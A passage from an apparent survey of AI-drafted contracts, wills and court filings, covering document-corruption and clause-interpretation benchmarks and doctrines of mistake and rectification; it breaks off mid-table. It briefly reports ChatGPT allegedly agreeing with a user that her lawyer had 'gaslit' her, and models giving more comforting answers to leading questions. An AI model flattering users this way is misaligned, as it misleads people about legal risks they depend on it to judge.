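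Harvey has since added 500 tasks on drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) announced them without scores. In its example, two companies have exchanged several versions of a services contract. The other side's latest version adds a 50 percent fee for ending the contract early and moves disputes to arbitration in Delaware, among other changes. The model has to accept the points the sides have converged on, keep bargaining where it has authority, reject a right to terminate after a single bad month, and refer the choice of law to a person.

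It can do this because the client's wishes are in the files. Old emails record what each side conceded, and a playbook sets out which terms the company accepts and when a person must decide. A café owner has no playbook, so a model that scored perfectly on these tasks could still misjudge what she would give up.

### What repeated revision does to a document

When Williams revised the used-car contract with ChatGPT, the date for handing over the car's title changed, although the instructions hadn't mentioned it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested on a large scale whether models damage documents in this way. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 types of document and 310 sets of working files, each built around a real document.

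Checking an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided needing one by using edits that a second instruction can undo. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session with no memory of the split, merges them back into date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger.

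In their notation, s is the original document and ŝ₁₀ is what remains after ten such round trips, or 20 edits. The score is

RS@20 = sim(s, ŝ₁₀)

where sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1, usually given as a percentage. The researchers wrote a separate program to calculate it for each type of document. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, while writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams doesn't.

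All 19 models in the test damaged the documents, losing half of the content on average over 20 edits. The three best models lost about 25 percent on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least, about 19 percent, with a final score of 80.9, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.1 and GPT 5.4 at 71.5. After four edits, which is closer to what someone might request for a lease, these three had lost between 6 and 11 percent.

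Most of the damage came from occasional large failures. Round trips in which a document lost at least ten points accounted for about 80 percent of the total loss, and 38 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs contained at least one such round trip. Weaker models tended to delete material, while most of the loss in the leading models came from content that was still there but wrong. These errors are harder to notice because the document keeps its length and shape.

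Longer documents scored lower. In a separate experiment with GPT 5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) scored 91.4 after 20 edits, while those of about 10,000 tokens scored 59.9. Irrelevant files in the prompt also lowered the scores. Four OpenAI models scored about six points lower on average when given tools to edit files and run code.

Laban and colleagues report results for ledgers, recipes, subtitles, fiction and computer code, among others, but not for contracts or other legal documents. They chose fields that use specialised text formats rather than ordinary office files. It is unclear how well the models would handle contracts. They did worse on natural prose than on code, which suggests they might do worse on contracts too, but they did better on repetitive text, and contracts repeat many phrases.

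The 25 percent figure probably overstates the danger for someone making a few small changes to a lease. Many of the benchmark's edits reorganise the whole document, and the models did worse on these than on local changes to wording. The models tested are also no longer the newest, and later ones may well do better, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT 5.4. Even a lower rate of damage would be a problem in binding documents, because one altered notice period can matter more than a page of damaged recitals.

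### Drafts that favour someone else

A draft can include everything the user asked for and still favour the other party on whatever the user left open. Landlords, employers and software companies write many of the contracts in circulation to protect themselves. The usual wording for a lease therefore often favours the landlord, and a tenant who asks for "a standard lease" may get that wording without realising that other versions exist.

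The consumer clauses in Narayanan and Singh's test fit this pattern. Their main fault was shifting too much risk to the customer through broad disclaimers, weak remedies and terms the company could change on its own. One sample reads "User waives all legal claims permanently." If the customer requested the contract, this is clearly not what they wanted. If the company requested it, it may be satisfied with the clause until a court refuses to enforce it.

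A model may also vary its advice according to who the client is. Snell tested this in early 2025 for *Artificial Incompetence?*, a student note in the *Southern California Law Review*, using GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Snell had the model advise a tenant on each of 30 ordinary commercial lease provisions, changing only whether the prompt described the tenant as an individual, a small private company, a large public company or a nonprofit. The model rated each provision from 0 (acceptable) to 100 (the client should renegotiate it).

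The same prompt can produce different numbers, so Snell averaged the model's five most likely answers, weighting each by the probability the model assigned it. For the clause describing the premises, the most likely answer to an individual was 25, with a probability of 79 percent, and the weighted average was 31.7.

The model urged renegotiation more strongly for every type of organisation than for an individual. The average gap was 4.0 points for small companies, 3.0 for large ones and 3.7 for nonprofits. The gap was small on most provisions but large on a few, and on one the small company's score was 39 points above the individual's. The individual's score was never more than 8.4 points above any organisation's.

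Snell reads this as discrimination against individuals, and suggests that the model may assume they have less bargaining power. They often do, so the advice could be realistic about what a landlord will concede. But the question was whether the client should renegotiate, and an individual with a bad clause has as much reason to try as a company does. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one old model and one prompt wording, and the average gaps are small.

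The experiment also tested advice, not drafting. If a drafting tool had the same tendency, it would leave more of the landlord's terms in an individual's lease than in a company's. The tenant would have little chance of noticing, because he would see only his own draft.

### Court filings that miss the issue

A filing has to give the court a reason to grant what the user wants. A draft can repeat her grievance faithfully without giving that reason, so it can fail her even if she would object to none of its clauses.

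*Victoria appeal court sees no prospect of success in AI-prepared case* (Carolino, 2026) describes an Australian case, *Nikolaou v State Trustees Limited*. A man died in 2005, and for more than 18 years his family dealt with his estate as if he had left no will. In 2024 one of his sons produced a copy of a 1990 will that gave the son much more than he would otherwise receive. Both sides accepted that the will had existed and that the father had signed it properly.

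The dispute was about what had happened to the will since. The father had kept it, and the law presumed that he had destroyed it to revoke it. The son had to rebut that presumption. Evidence from the solicitor who had prepared the will couldn't help, because it didn't show what happened after the will left the solicitor's office.

After a judge ruled against him, the son asked Victoria's Court of Appeal for permission to appeal, which it refused in 2026. He had apparently used AI to prepare his written case, which cited authorities that were irrelevant or didn't exist. The court accepted that people may use AI to help with written submissions, but said they should not rely on it to produce a document that persuasively addresses the real issues. It thought the son's written case had failed to address them persuasively.

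The AI-prepared case didn't do what the son needed, but a better document would probably not have saved the appeal. He claimed that a solicitor acting for his mother had destroyed the will in 2009, but also said that he had searched for it in 2014 and 2015. He also didn't explain why he had agreed to administer the estate in 2022 if he had known about the will all along.

Some drafts never take effect because a court refuses to accept them. Carolino (2026) reports in *Federal Court denies leave to file pleading called ‘AI slop’* that Australia's Federal Court refused to let a party in an insurance dispute file a pleading that had been labelled "AI slop". The judge found it highly repetitive, confusing and hard to follow.

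A draft can also create new trouble for the person who files it. *FCFCOA denies unlawful termination claim* (Carolino, 2026) describes a man who put "blind faith" in an AI "legal expert" when he sued over losing his job. He lost, and the judge said his reliance on a misleading list of evidence had come close to contempt of court.

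## What the law does when a signed document does not match what was meant

Under the objective theory of contract, judges start with how a reasonable reader would understand the words, not with what either side had in mind. In the House of Lords' *Chartbrook Ltd v Persimmon Homes Ltd & Ors* (2009), a leading English case, the judges asked what the contract would have meant to a reasonable person with the background knowledge available to both parties. American courts ordinarily start from the same place. In the California Supreme Court's *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001), a car dealer's advertisement counted as an offer despite a misprinted price, because the buyer had no reason to know of the mistake.

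The theory protects people who rely on a document's text. The designer saw the contract but not the chat in which the café owner asked for it, and may have set the price with the ownership clause in mind. In practice, though, the theory is not absolute. The law review article *Unilateral Mistake* argues that judges keep considering what people actually thought, and some of the remedies below depend on this. The owner could try each of them, but she would probably lose against a designer who read the clause and took it at face value.

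### Obvious slips and doubtful words

Judges can sometimes correct a mistake by interpreting the contract. In Chartbrook, the housebuilder Persimmon agreed to develop land in London and pay its owner, Chartbrook, for it. Part of the price was an extra payment on each flat, defined as 23.4 percent "of the price achieved for each Residential Unit in excess of" a guaranteed minimum, less certain selling costs. For a typical flat, the minimum was £53,438 and the expected sale price about £200,000.

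Ordinary grammar supported Chartbrook's reading, which was to subtract the minimum from the sale price and take 23.4 percent of the rest. For a £200,000 flat, that gives £34,295 before costs. Persimmon argued that the payment was only the amount by which 23.4 percent of the sale price exceeded the minimum. For the same flat, 23.4 percent is £46,800, which is below the minimum, so nothing would be due. Across the whole site, Chartbrook's reading produced £4,484,862 and Persimmon's produced £897,051.

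The House of Lords chose Persimmon's reading because Chartbrook's would have made the "additional" payment due on practically every flat, which made no commercial sense. Lord Hoffmann said a court can make such a correction only if it is clear both that something has gone wrong with the language and what a reasonable person would have understood the parties to mean. If both conditions are met, the court may rearrange the words as much as it needs to. Three judges in the lower courts had preferred the grammatical reading, so even experienced judges can disagree about whether a mistake is obvious.

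Some model errors would meet these conditions. A judge would have little trouble correcting the name in the consulting agreement where GPT-4 changed Alice Apple to Alice Brown. The two sisters in Leeds might also persuade a judge that "Delaware" was a mistake for England, since their loan has no connection with Delaware.

The café owner's clause probably meets neither condition. Transferring the designs on full payment sensibly protects a designer who might not be paid. Even if a judge thought the clause produced the wrong result when the owner stopped early, it wouldn't be clear how to correct it, because she might have accepted any of several other arrangements. A one-sided result doesn't prove a mistake either. Lord Hoffmann pointed out that an outside reader can't tell whether the favoured party gave something up elsewhere or the other party made a bad bargain.

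Her better argument is that "all fees under this Agreement" could mean only the fees that fell due before the agreement ended. Those came to $8,000, and she paid them. This is the less likely reading, but a judge might find it reasonable.

A rule about doubtful wording then favours the designer over the owner. It appears in section 206 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, an unofficial summary of contract law that American courts often follow. When a term has more than one reasonable meaning, courts generally prefer the one that works against "the party who supplies the words or from whom a writing otherwise proceeds." The model composed the clause, but the designer received it from the owner, so the owner counts as the drafter, as she would if she had copied a form from a book. If the designer had sent her an AI-written contract, the rule would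 help her. When two people write the prompts together, as Williams's imaginary car buyer and seller did, neither is clearly the drafter, so the rule has little effect.

### Mistakes that both sides made

A court can also change the document itself, a remedy that American lawyers call reformation and English lawyers call rectification. Under section 155 of the Restatement, a court may reform a document that fails to express the parties' agreement because both parties were mistaken about its contents or effect. It may not do so if the change would unfairly affect outsiders, such as a later good-faith buyer of the property.

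English judges have disagreed about whose view of the agreement counts. Lord Hoffmann suggested in Chartbrook that a court should ask what a reasonable observer would have taken the parties' common intention to be. The Court of Appeal rejected this in its 2019 decision in FSHC v GLAS, quoted at length in *David Lascelles writes on important Court of Appeal decision on rectification* (Lascelles, 2019). A claimant must prove either that the document fails to carry out a contract the parties had already concluded, or that both parties actually had the same intention when they signed and the document, by mistake, didn't record it. In the second case, they must also have understood from their communications that they shared this intention, which the court called an "outward expression of accord".

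The UK Supreme Court supported this approach in *National Union of Rail, Maritime and Transport Workers v Tyne and Wear* (2024), a dispute over a collective agreement. The judges stressed that rectification corrects documents and doesn't improve the bargains behind them. In a passage that *Rectification (Collatory Case)* (Hill, 2026) reproduces, they also explained that the remedy covers more than typing errors. It can apply when the parties meant to use the words they used but both misunderstood how a court would read them.

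Rectification, in which a court corrects a signed document to match what the parties meant, could help people who sign AI drafts. Suppose a client and a designer agree by text message that the client will own a logo, then sign a draft that grants a "non-exclusive licence" because neither knows what the term means. The messages show what both of them intended. English courts refuse to consider negotiations when they interpret a contract, but they do consider them when someone asks for rectification.

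The café owner has no such messages. She and the designer never discussed what would happen if she stopped early, so a court would have no shared intention to write into the contract. It wouldn't be enough if each of them had privately thought she should keep the finished work. According to Ashfords' *Rectification*, Lord Justice Leggatt said in FSHC that rectification "should be difficult to prove", out of respect for the final written terms.

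People have a stronger case for correction when a model changes a document without being asked. Hill describes a 2025 case about pension scheme deeds, in which Mr Justice Richards accepted that people don't usually tell each other every change they don't intend to make. A court can therefore sometimes infer from their silence that a change was unintended, and an adviser's careless drafting doesn't prevent correction. In the earlier lease example, the model was asked only for a new rent day but also changed the landlord's "24 hours' notice" to "reasonable notice". A tenant who had kept the earlier draft and the message making that request would have good evidence of a mistake. The comparison is limited, though, because the two sides in the pension case were not bargaining against each other as a landlord and tenant do.

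### Mistakes that only one side made

When only one party is mistaken, a court is more likely to rescind the contract than rewrite it. Rescission undoes the deal and returns each side to where it started. In Donovan, a newspaper's staff mistakenly advertised a dealer's used Jaguar for $25,995, the price of an older one, instead of $37,995. A buyer who knew nothing of the error tried to pay the advertised price. The California Supreme Court held that the buyer and dealer had made a contract, but allowed the dealer to rescind it.

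The court followed section 153 of the Restatement and required the dealer to prove four things. The mistake had to concern a basic assumption behind the contract and make the exchange materially worse for the dealer. The dealer must not have borne the risk of the mistake, and enforcing the contract had to be unconscionable, which roughly means grossly unfair. The case is easier to make if the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. The Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, mentioned that possibility in February when it upheld a refusal to rescind a contract for mistake.

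Donovan looks promising for people who use AI. The dealer gave an intermediary the right information, but the intermediary published the wrong price. Nobody at the dealership checked the proof, but the court held that ordinary carelessness does not rule out relief. A seller whose AI tool changed $37,995 to $25,995 could make a similar argument.

The café owner's mistake differs from the dealer's because her contract contained no misprint. She misjudged what the ownership clause would do, or never thought about it. Her position is closer to that of a man in an earlier case, whom the court distinguished from the dealer. He had misunderstood what his contract required of him, which was not a mistake of fact, and he could have escaped the contract only if the other side had known of his misunderstanding. Under section 154 of the Restatement, a party also bears the risk of a mistake if she knows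 that her knowledge of the relevant facts is limited but treats it as sufficient. A designer's lawyer would say that this describes anyone who signs a contract she knows she doesn't fully understand.

Even if she won, rescission might return her $8,000, but the designer would keep the designs she wants. Her cheapest solution may be to offer the last $4,000 for them.

The owner's position would improve if the designer had acted dishonestly. English courts can rectify a contract when one party knew that the document misstated the other's intention and took advantage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 216. Reformation* describes a similar American rule for cases where one party was mistaken and the other committed fraud or misrepresentation. A message from the designer joking that the owner had no idea she could lose the logo would be useful evidence. But the designer did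 nothing wrong by merely reading the clause and pricing the job accordingly.

### Wills and court filings

Nobody bargains over the wording of a will, so a court can give more weight to what its maker wanted. Judges still begin with the words, and in the UK Supreme Court's *Marley v Rawlings and another* (2014), Lord Neuberger held that they should interpret wills in the same way as contracts. However, they have more freedom to correct a will than a contract.

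Alfred and Maureen Rawlings each meant to leave everything to the other, and then to Terry Marley, whom they treated as a son. Their solicitor handed each of them the other's will, and they signed without noticing. The error was discovered after both had died, when about £70,000 was at stake. The couple's two sons argued that Alfred's will was invalid, in which case they would inherit. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014) reported that the court rectified the will so that it contained the text Alfred had meant to sign.

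An English statute of 1982 allows courts to correct a will if the mistake came from a "clerical error" or a failure to understand the instructions of the person making it. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that Marley v Rawlings broadened the idea of a clerical error, which courts had read narrowly. If a model drafted a will that left the house to the wrong child despite a clear prompt, the will might qualify on either ground. But Parliament was thinking of human drafters, so a court would have to decide whether a chatbot can fail to understand instructions in the statutory sense.

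California's highest court went further in Estate of Duke (2015). Irving Duke's handwritten will left his estate to his wife, or to two charities if the couple died at the same moment. She died five years before him, a case the will didn't cover. The court held that judges may reform even an unambiguous will if clear and convincing evidence shows both that it misstates what its maker intended when he wrote it and what he specifically intended instead. It sent the case back so that the charities could try to prove this.

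Duke and the café owner both left out a case that later arose, but no one had agreed a price in reliance on Duke's wording. The rule still has limits. The man who left his savings "to my grandchildren Ana, Ben and Carla" did so a year before a fourth was born. If he meant to benefit those three, the will recorded his intention correctly at the time, and later events don't make it a mistake. If his prompt had been "divide my savings among all my grandchildren, including any born later", the saved chat might be the fourth grandchild's best evidence of a mistake.

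Court filings are easier to repair than signed contracts. In American federal courts, a plaintiff can generally amend a complaint once without permission, within 21 days of serving it or of the defendant's response. After that she needs the other side's consent or the judge's permission, which judges are supposed to give freely when justice requires. She can therefore often add a claim that the original complaint left out. But the deadline for suing may have passed, and an amendment may not prevent a penalty for an earlier false statement. Judges can also refuse permission, as Australia's Federal Court did with the pleading labelled "AI slop".

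### Text that nobody meant

An AI-drafted contract may contain a clause that neither party requested, wrote or read. Under the objective theory of contract, that clause can still express their agreement, because they adopted its words by signing, and the court asks what a reasonable reader would take those words to mean. Lord Hoffmann described English law as "depersonalising the contracting parties" for this purpose. People have long been bound by printed forms they never read, although a lawyer had usually chosen each clause for a reason.

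That difference could affect how judges work out the reasonable meaning. In Chartbrook, the House of Lords presumed that people rarely make linguistic mistakes in formal documents, because most drafters choose their words with care. Lord Hoffmann also argued that a figure as exact as £53,438 must have been a careful estimate of the land's value, because nobody guessing at a future market collapse would pick such a number. But a model can produce an equally exact figure that nobody calculated.

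A judge who knew that an AI had written the text would have less reason to draw such conclusions, and perhaps more reason to accept that the document contained a mistake. But a counterparty who didn't know would read the document as if a person had written it, and the objective theory exists to protect that counterparty. Courts will probably favour the counterparty, at least when it is the AI user who complains.

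People who never thought about a clause may be unable to have it rectified. The clause still binds them, because a reasonable reader would think they had agreed to it. But rectification requires an intention that both sides actually held, and they may have had none.

In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered how the law of mistake applies when computer programs make a contract without human negotiators. The contracts were between trading programs on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault in the exchange's systems, B2C2's program sold Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the other traders had made a mistake and that B2C2 must have known about it. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known, since the program only carried out the programmer's instructions. The programmer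 had set an extreme fallback price, but not to exploit someone's mistake, so Quoine's defence failed. Lord Mance dissented, and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

The majority's approach suits programs that always give the same output for the same input. Wang (2024) observes in *Prompts and Large Language Models* that language models don't work this way. Someone who types a prompt can't predict the clauses the model will produce, so what she knew when she typed it reveals little about them. If AI agents negotiate and accept contracts for both sides, courts will need another way to decide whose knowledge counts. The café case is simpler because a judge can ask what the designer knew.

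### Prompts as evidence of intent

The prompt is often the only record of what an AI user wanted. The main obstacle to using it as evidence is the parol evidence rule, which stops people from relying on earlier talks or drafts to add to or contradict a complete written contract. Wang examines how the rule might apply to prompts under Australian law, and the answer depends on who saw the prompt.

A court can't interpret the contract using a prompt that only one party saw, because the prompt is evidence of a private intention. If both parties agreed on the prompts, a court could use them as shared background to interpret ambiguous text, but not to override a clear term. Prompts that the parties attached to the contract become part of it. Wang thinks any of these prompts, even a private one, could be evidence for rectifying a mistake that both parties made.

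A private prompt would provide only half the evidence that claim needs, because it doesn't show what the other party meant. The café owner's prompt also leaves open what she owns if she stops early. Attaching prompts that both parties have agreed on would be more useful, but the parties would also need to decide whether the prompt or the clause prevails when the two conflict.

Wang suggests that a subjective theory of contract dominates in the United States, so prompts might carry more weight there. In Donovan, however, the California Supreme Court held that a party's outward expression of assent ordinarily controls. Prompts may matter more in countries such as France, where courts treat the parties' intentions as a question of fact, as Lord Hoffmann noted in Chartbrook. Several international codes also direct courts to consider prior negotiations.

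The House of Lords kept negotiations out of interpretation partly because the parties' statements would be "drenched in subjectivity", and because people might write them to impress a later judge. Private prompts to an AI are even easier to write for that purpose. But a dated chat from before any dispute is still better evidence than what someone remembers three years later, so a judge could reasonably admit it and decide how far to trust it. Lord Hoffmann acknowledged that the existing rule sometimes holds people to terms that a full look at the negotiations would show they hadn't intended, but he defended it by saying that people can usually avoid surprises by reading carefully before they sign. Careful reading gives less protection to a signer who can read every word of a clause and still not understand its effect.

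### When chat records reach court

Courts already use chat records as evidence. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a Delaware ruling of March 2026, Fortis Advisors v. Krafton. Krafton, a South Korean game publisher, bought a studio for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio met its revenue targets. When the studio looked likely to meet them, Krafton's chief executive asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying. The court found that he "followed most of" its recommendations, including blocking the release of a game, and quoted the chats in its decision. It held that Krafton had broken the contract, ordered it to reinstate the studio's chief executive, and gave the studio more than eight extra months to meet the targets.

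The chats in that case were evidence of why someone broke a contract, not of what its words meant. Chats could similarly be evidence of a person's state of mind in a dispute about mistake. If the model had warned the café owner that she would lose the designs by stopping early, and she had signed anyway, the chat would defeat any claim that she misunderstood.

It is less clear whether she could keep the chat private. The Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law's *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* compares two federal cases from February 2026 that reached different results. In Warner v. Gilbarco, an employer asked for everything about a former employee's use of AI in her discrimination suit. The former employee was representing herself, and the court protected her ChatGPT conversations as "work product", which shields a party's preparations for litigation. In United States v. Heppner,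 the defendant had lawyers but had used Anthropic's Claude without their direction. The court held that his conversations weren't work product and that attorney-client privilege didn't cover them either. Claude was a third party, and Anthropic's terms allowed the company to collect what users typed.

The journal attributes the difference mainly to how each judge saw the technology, as a drafting tool in Warner and as an outside party in Heppner. It probably also mattered that the defendant had lawyers, since the court stressed that his chats were not done on their instructions and did not reflect their strategy. Neither ruling helps someone drafting a contract much, because work product protection covers preparation for a lawsuit. The café owner wrote her prompt when no one was expecting a dispute, so the designer's lawyer could probably obtain it.

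### The provider's responsibility

Nippon Life v. OpenAI, a federal case in Illinois, may partly test whether a user can hold the company that supplied the AI responsible for a bad draft. Nippon alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and later asked her lawyer about reopening it, and that he told her the release she had signed prevented this. According to Nippon, ChatGPT agreed with her that he had "gaslit" her, and she dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings.

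Nippon is suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. Nippon answers that OpenAI is responsible for its product even if ChatGPT cannot know or intend anything. The case was still pending when Kalish described it in October 2026. Kalish finds it odd that Nippon relied on a nineteenth-century statute about unlicensed individuals, when a 1917 Illinois law specifically forbids corporations from providing legal services.

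Nippon was the user's opponent and wants compensation for the trouble her filings caused. A victory for Nippon would not establish that OpenAI owes anything to a user whose contract or will turns out badly, but a ruling that ChatGPT practises law could encourage such users to sue.

Regulators have acted on the claims providers make about their services. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and offered to produce legal documents. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's. An order that became final in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It also forbids the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

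The order concerns advertising, so it gives little help to someone whose provider promised nothing about legal quality. The café owner would need a claim of her own, perhaps for negligence, and would have to persuade a court that the provider owed her a duty of care. She would also have to show that the draft was defective, even though a designer's lawyer might well have written a similar ownership clause.

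## Whether language models can tell what a clause means

The courts would probably not help the café owner, so her best chance was to find the problem before she signed. She could have pasted the draft into a chatbot and asked, "If I stop after two payments, do I own the designs?" The answer would have helped only if the model interpreted "upon payment in full of all fees under this Agreement" as a court probably would. If it took "all fees" to mean the fees due so far, it would have answered yes, and she would have signed the same contract with more confidence.

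Every automatic check on a draft depends on software first working out what the contract requires, whether it then restates the contract in plain English, tries it out on an invented situation, or translates it into a formal language a computer can run. A misreading at that first stage carries through to the result, where the user usually can't see it.

### Finding clauses and drawing conclusions from them

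Researchers began with the easier task of finding clauses. In the 2021 Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), experts labelled important clauses in contracts, such as those on termination or governing law. Researchers use it to test whether a program can find the same clauses. A program that did well could have pointed the café owner to the ownership clause, but it couldn't have told her what would happen after two payments.

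ContractNLI, a dataset from the same year, is more relevant to her question. Its task is natural language inference (NLI), which here means deciding whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. A made-up example in the same style could use the consultant's promise from earlier: "The Consultant shall not disclose the Client's information to any person."

| Statement | Correct answer |
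|---|---|
| The consultant may not tell a competitor what the client pays its suppliers. | Supported |
| The consultant may send the client's invoices to her accountant. | Contradicted |
| The consultant must delete the client's files when the work ends. | Left open |

A model that answers the accountant question correctly has noticed the missing exception, which many human readers would miss. But the format suits statements that a careful reader can settle. "All fees" has a likely reading and a less likely one. The café owner needed to be told "probably not, though a judge could disagree", and none of the three answers expresses that.

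### Flaws planted in contracts

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models noticed flaws inserted into contracts from both collections. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, made about 24,000 changes, producing more than 7,500 altered contracts. The changes introduced vague wording, missing terms, misused terminology, broken structure or outright inconsistency. Each of these five could conflict with either another part of the contract or the law, making ten kinds of flaw.

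The test covered four models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. In the simplest task, they answered yes or no to whether a contract contained a discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for over 90 percent of the altered contracts from CUAD, but its accuracy on altered and original contracts together was about 48 percent, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Those figures imply that it also answered yes for about 95 percent of the originals. Some of those answers may have been right, since real contracts have flaws of their own, but a checker that flags nearly every contract doesn't show the user where to look. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered yes less often, but its accuracy was still only 46 to 55 percent, depending on the kind of flaw.

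Missing terms were especially hard to spot. Among the ContractNLI contracts, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 93.8 percent of those with flaws in their internal structure, but only 62.6 percent of those missing something the law required. GPT-4o-mini and Llama also did worst on these omissions. A missing exception, like the one in the consultant's promise, is the same kind of omission.

The models explained flaws clearly but incompletely. Roy Choudhury and colleagues had them identify each faulty passage and say what was wrong with it, and two judge models scored the explanations from 0 to 5. Average scores ranged from 3.5 to 4.4 for clarity and from 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. When a flaw broke a law, the best model named the right law less than 14 percent of the time. Someone who asks a chatbot why a clause is risky could therefore get an explanation that is easy to follow but leaves out the main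 risk.

These were small or mid-sized models, and today's best would very likely do better. A model generated the planted flaws and another model prompt screened them. The three people who reviewed a sample were specialists in language technology, not lawyers, so a lawyer might not count every planted change as a flaw.

### Different answers to the same question

A model that usually reads a clause correctly is still hard to rely on if its answer depends on chance. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured how often this happens on difficult cases. The study used 500 decisions by American federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each into the facts and the best arguments for both sides, with the names changed so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case.

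The researchers then had each model choose which side should win, 20 times per question. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero. Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave inconsistent answers to 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50.4 percent. The researchers also tested o1, whose temperature they couldn't change, on 50 of the questions, and it gave inconsistent answers to 14 of them.

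Judges had disagreed about these cases too, so the conflicting answers may partly reflect real difficulty. A legal expert who compared pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the arguments were weighed. The cases also concerned federal law rather than the wording of private contracts. Still, someone checking a draft would see no sign in a single confident answer that the question was in doubt, as in the ambiguity collapse described earlier.

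Repeating a question can help reveal that a model's answers are inconsistent. If a model favours one side in 14 answers out of 20, three attempts will all agree only about 37 percent of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), so the user will probably see the conflict. But agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o picked the same winner 79 percent of the time, while each matched the court's decision in only 53 or 54 percent of its answers.

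The wording of a question can affect a model's answer as much as chance does. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) used 138 invented disputes based on real insurance contracts. In one, a policy covers accessories in the car, and an accident damages the driver's navigation system. More than 1,300 Americans had already judged such disputes, about 30 people per dispute. The study tested 15 models: GPT-4 and 14 that anyone can download, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and GPT-2 families. Each model received every dispute in nine wordings. The changes included swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" and asking whether the model agreed that the policy did not cover the loss.

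Out of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. That makes the models look worse than they were, because in one wording the model had to say whether it *disagreed* that the policyholder was *not* covered, which confuses people too. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under at least seven wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Some of the smaller models seem to have hardly used the text. Three of them gave the same answer to every dispute when asked the plainest version of the question.

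Leading questions had a large effect on the version of Llama 70B trained to follow instructions. When the researchers asked whether it agreed that the loss was not covered, rather than covered, the share of verdicts in favour of cover fell by 46 percentage points, leaving nearly all of them against cover. A café owner who types "I keep the designs, don't I?" could get a more comforting answer than one who asks who owns them.

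Casual phrasing can change the answer too. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) asked GPT-3.5 Judge Newsom's question about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. They asked it 1,000 times in formal English and 1,000 times in a version that began "whats landscaping mean?" The model answered no 7.8 percent of the time to the formal version and 42.4 percent of the time to the casual one. Most of the other answers were "maybe". GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, but the paper's explanation applies more widely. Companies build chatbots to pick up cues about what each user wants, which makes them better assistants but less dependable for judging what words mean.

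Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with people's, and GPT-4 came closest. With the plainest wording, its probabilities accounted for 60 percent of the variation in how many people thought a loss was covered. With the best cut-off, they predicted the majority's view 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always answering "covered". In one dispute, the policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. An artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins the walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17 percent of people did, presumably because the tub held paint rather than water.

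The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested phrasing more intensively on fewer questions, with 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes. Choi concluded that models' judgments depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Generative Gap Filling*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, reanalyses those results and finds that the effect of wording varies widely between disputes. The verdict of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 changed in at most 3 percent of the paraphrases in two disputes, 2 to 9 percent in a third, and 28 to 52 percent in the other two. Arbel and Hoffman had a stake in the outcome, since Choi was criticising a method they had proposed. But if they are right, some questions get steady answers and others don't, and a user can't tell from one reply which kind she has asked.

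### Predicting a hidden term

*Generative Gap Filling* tests how well models do when they have a whole contract to work with, apart from one hidden term. Arbel and Hoffman took signed contracts from court records, removed a term the parties had negotiated, and wrote a dispute that the term would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose the outcome from four options. Arbel and Hoffman could mark the answers because they had the missing words.

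One contract was between a rapper and a talent agency. In the dispute, the rapper cancelled a show after a fall, and the agency still wanted its commission. The hidden term entitled the agency to commission for any cancellation not caused by its own gross negligence. Another section stated that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission, which was a good clue for an attentive reader. The other contracts were an injured worker's fee agreement with a law firm and a tea company's agreement to buy bottles.

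The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges. Six models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1) each took the same test 20 times. Arbel and Hoffman also tested models with only the contract's title, and with versions rewritten to favour the opposite party.

| Reader and material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
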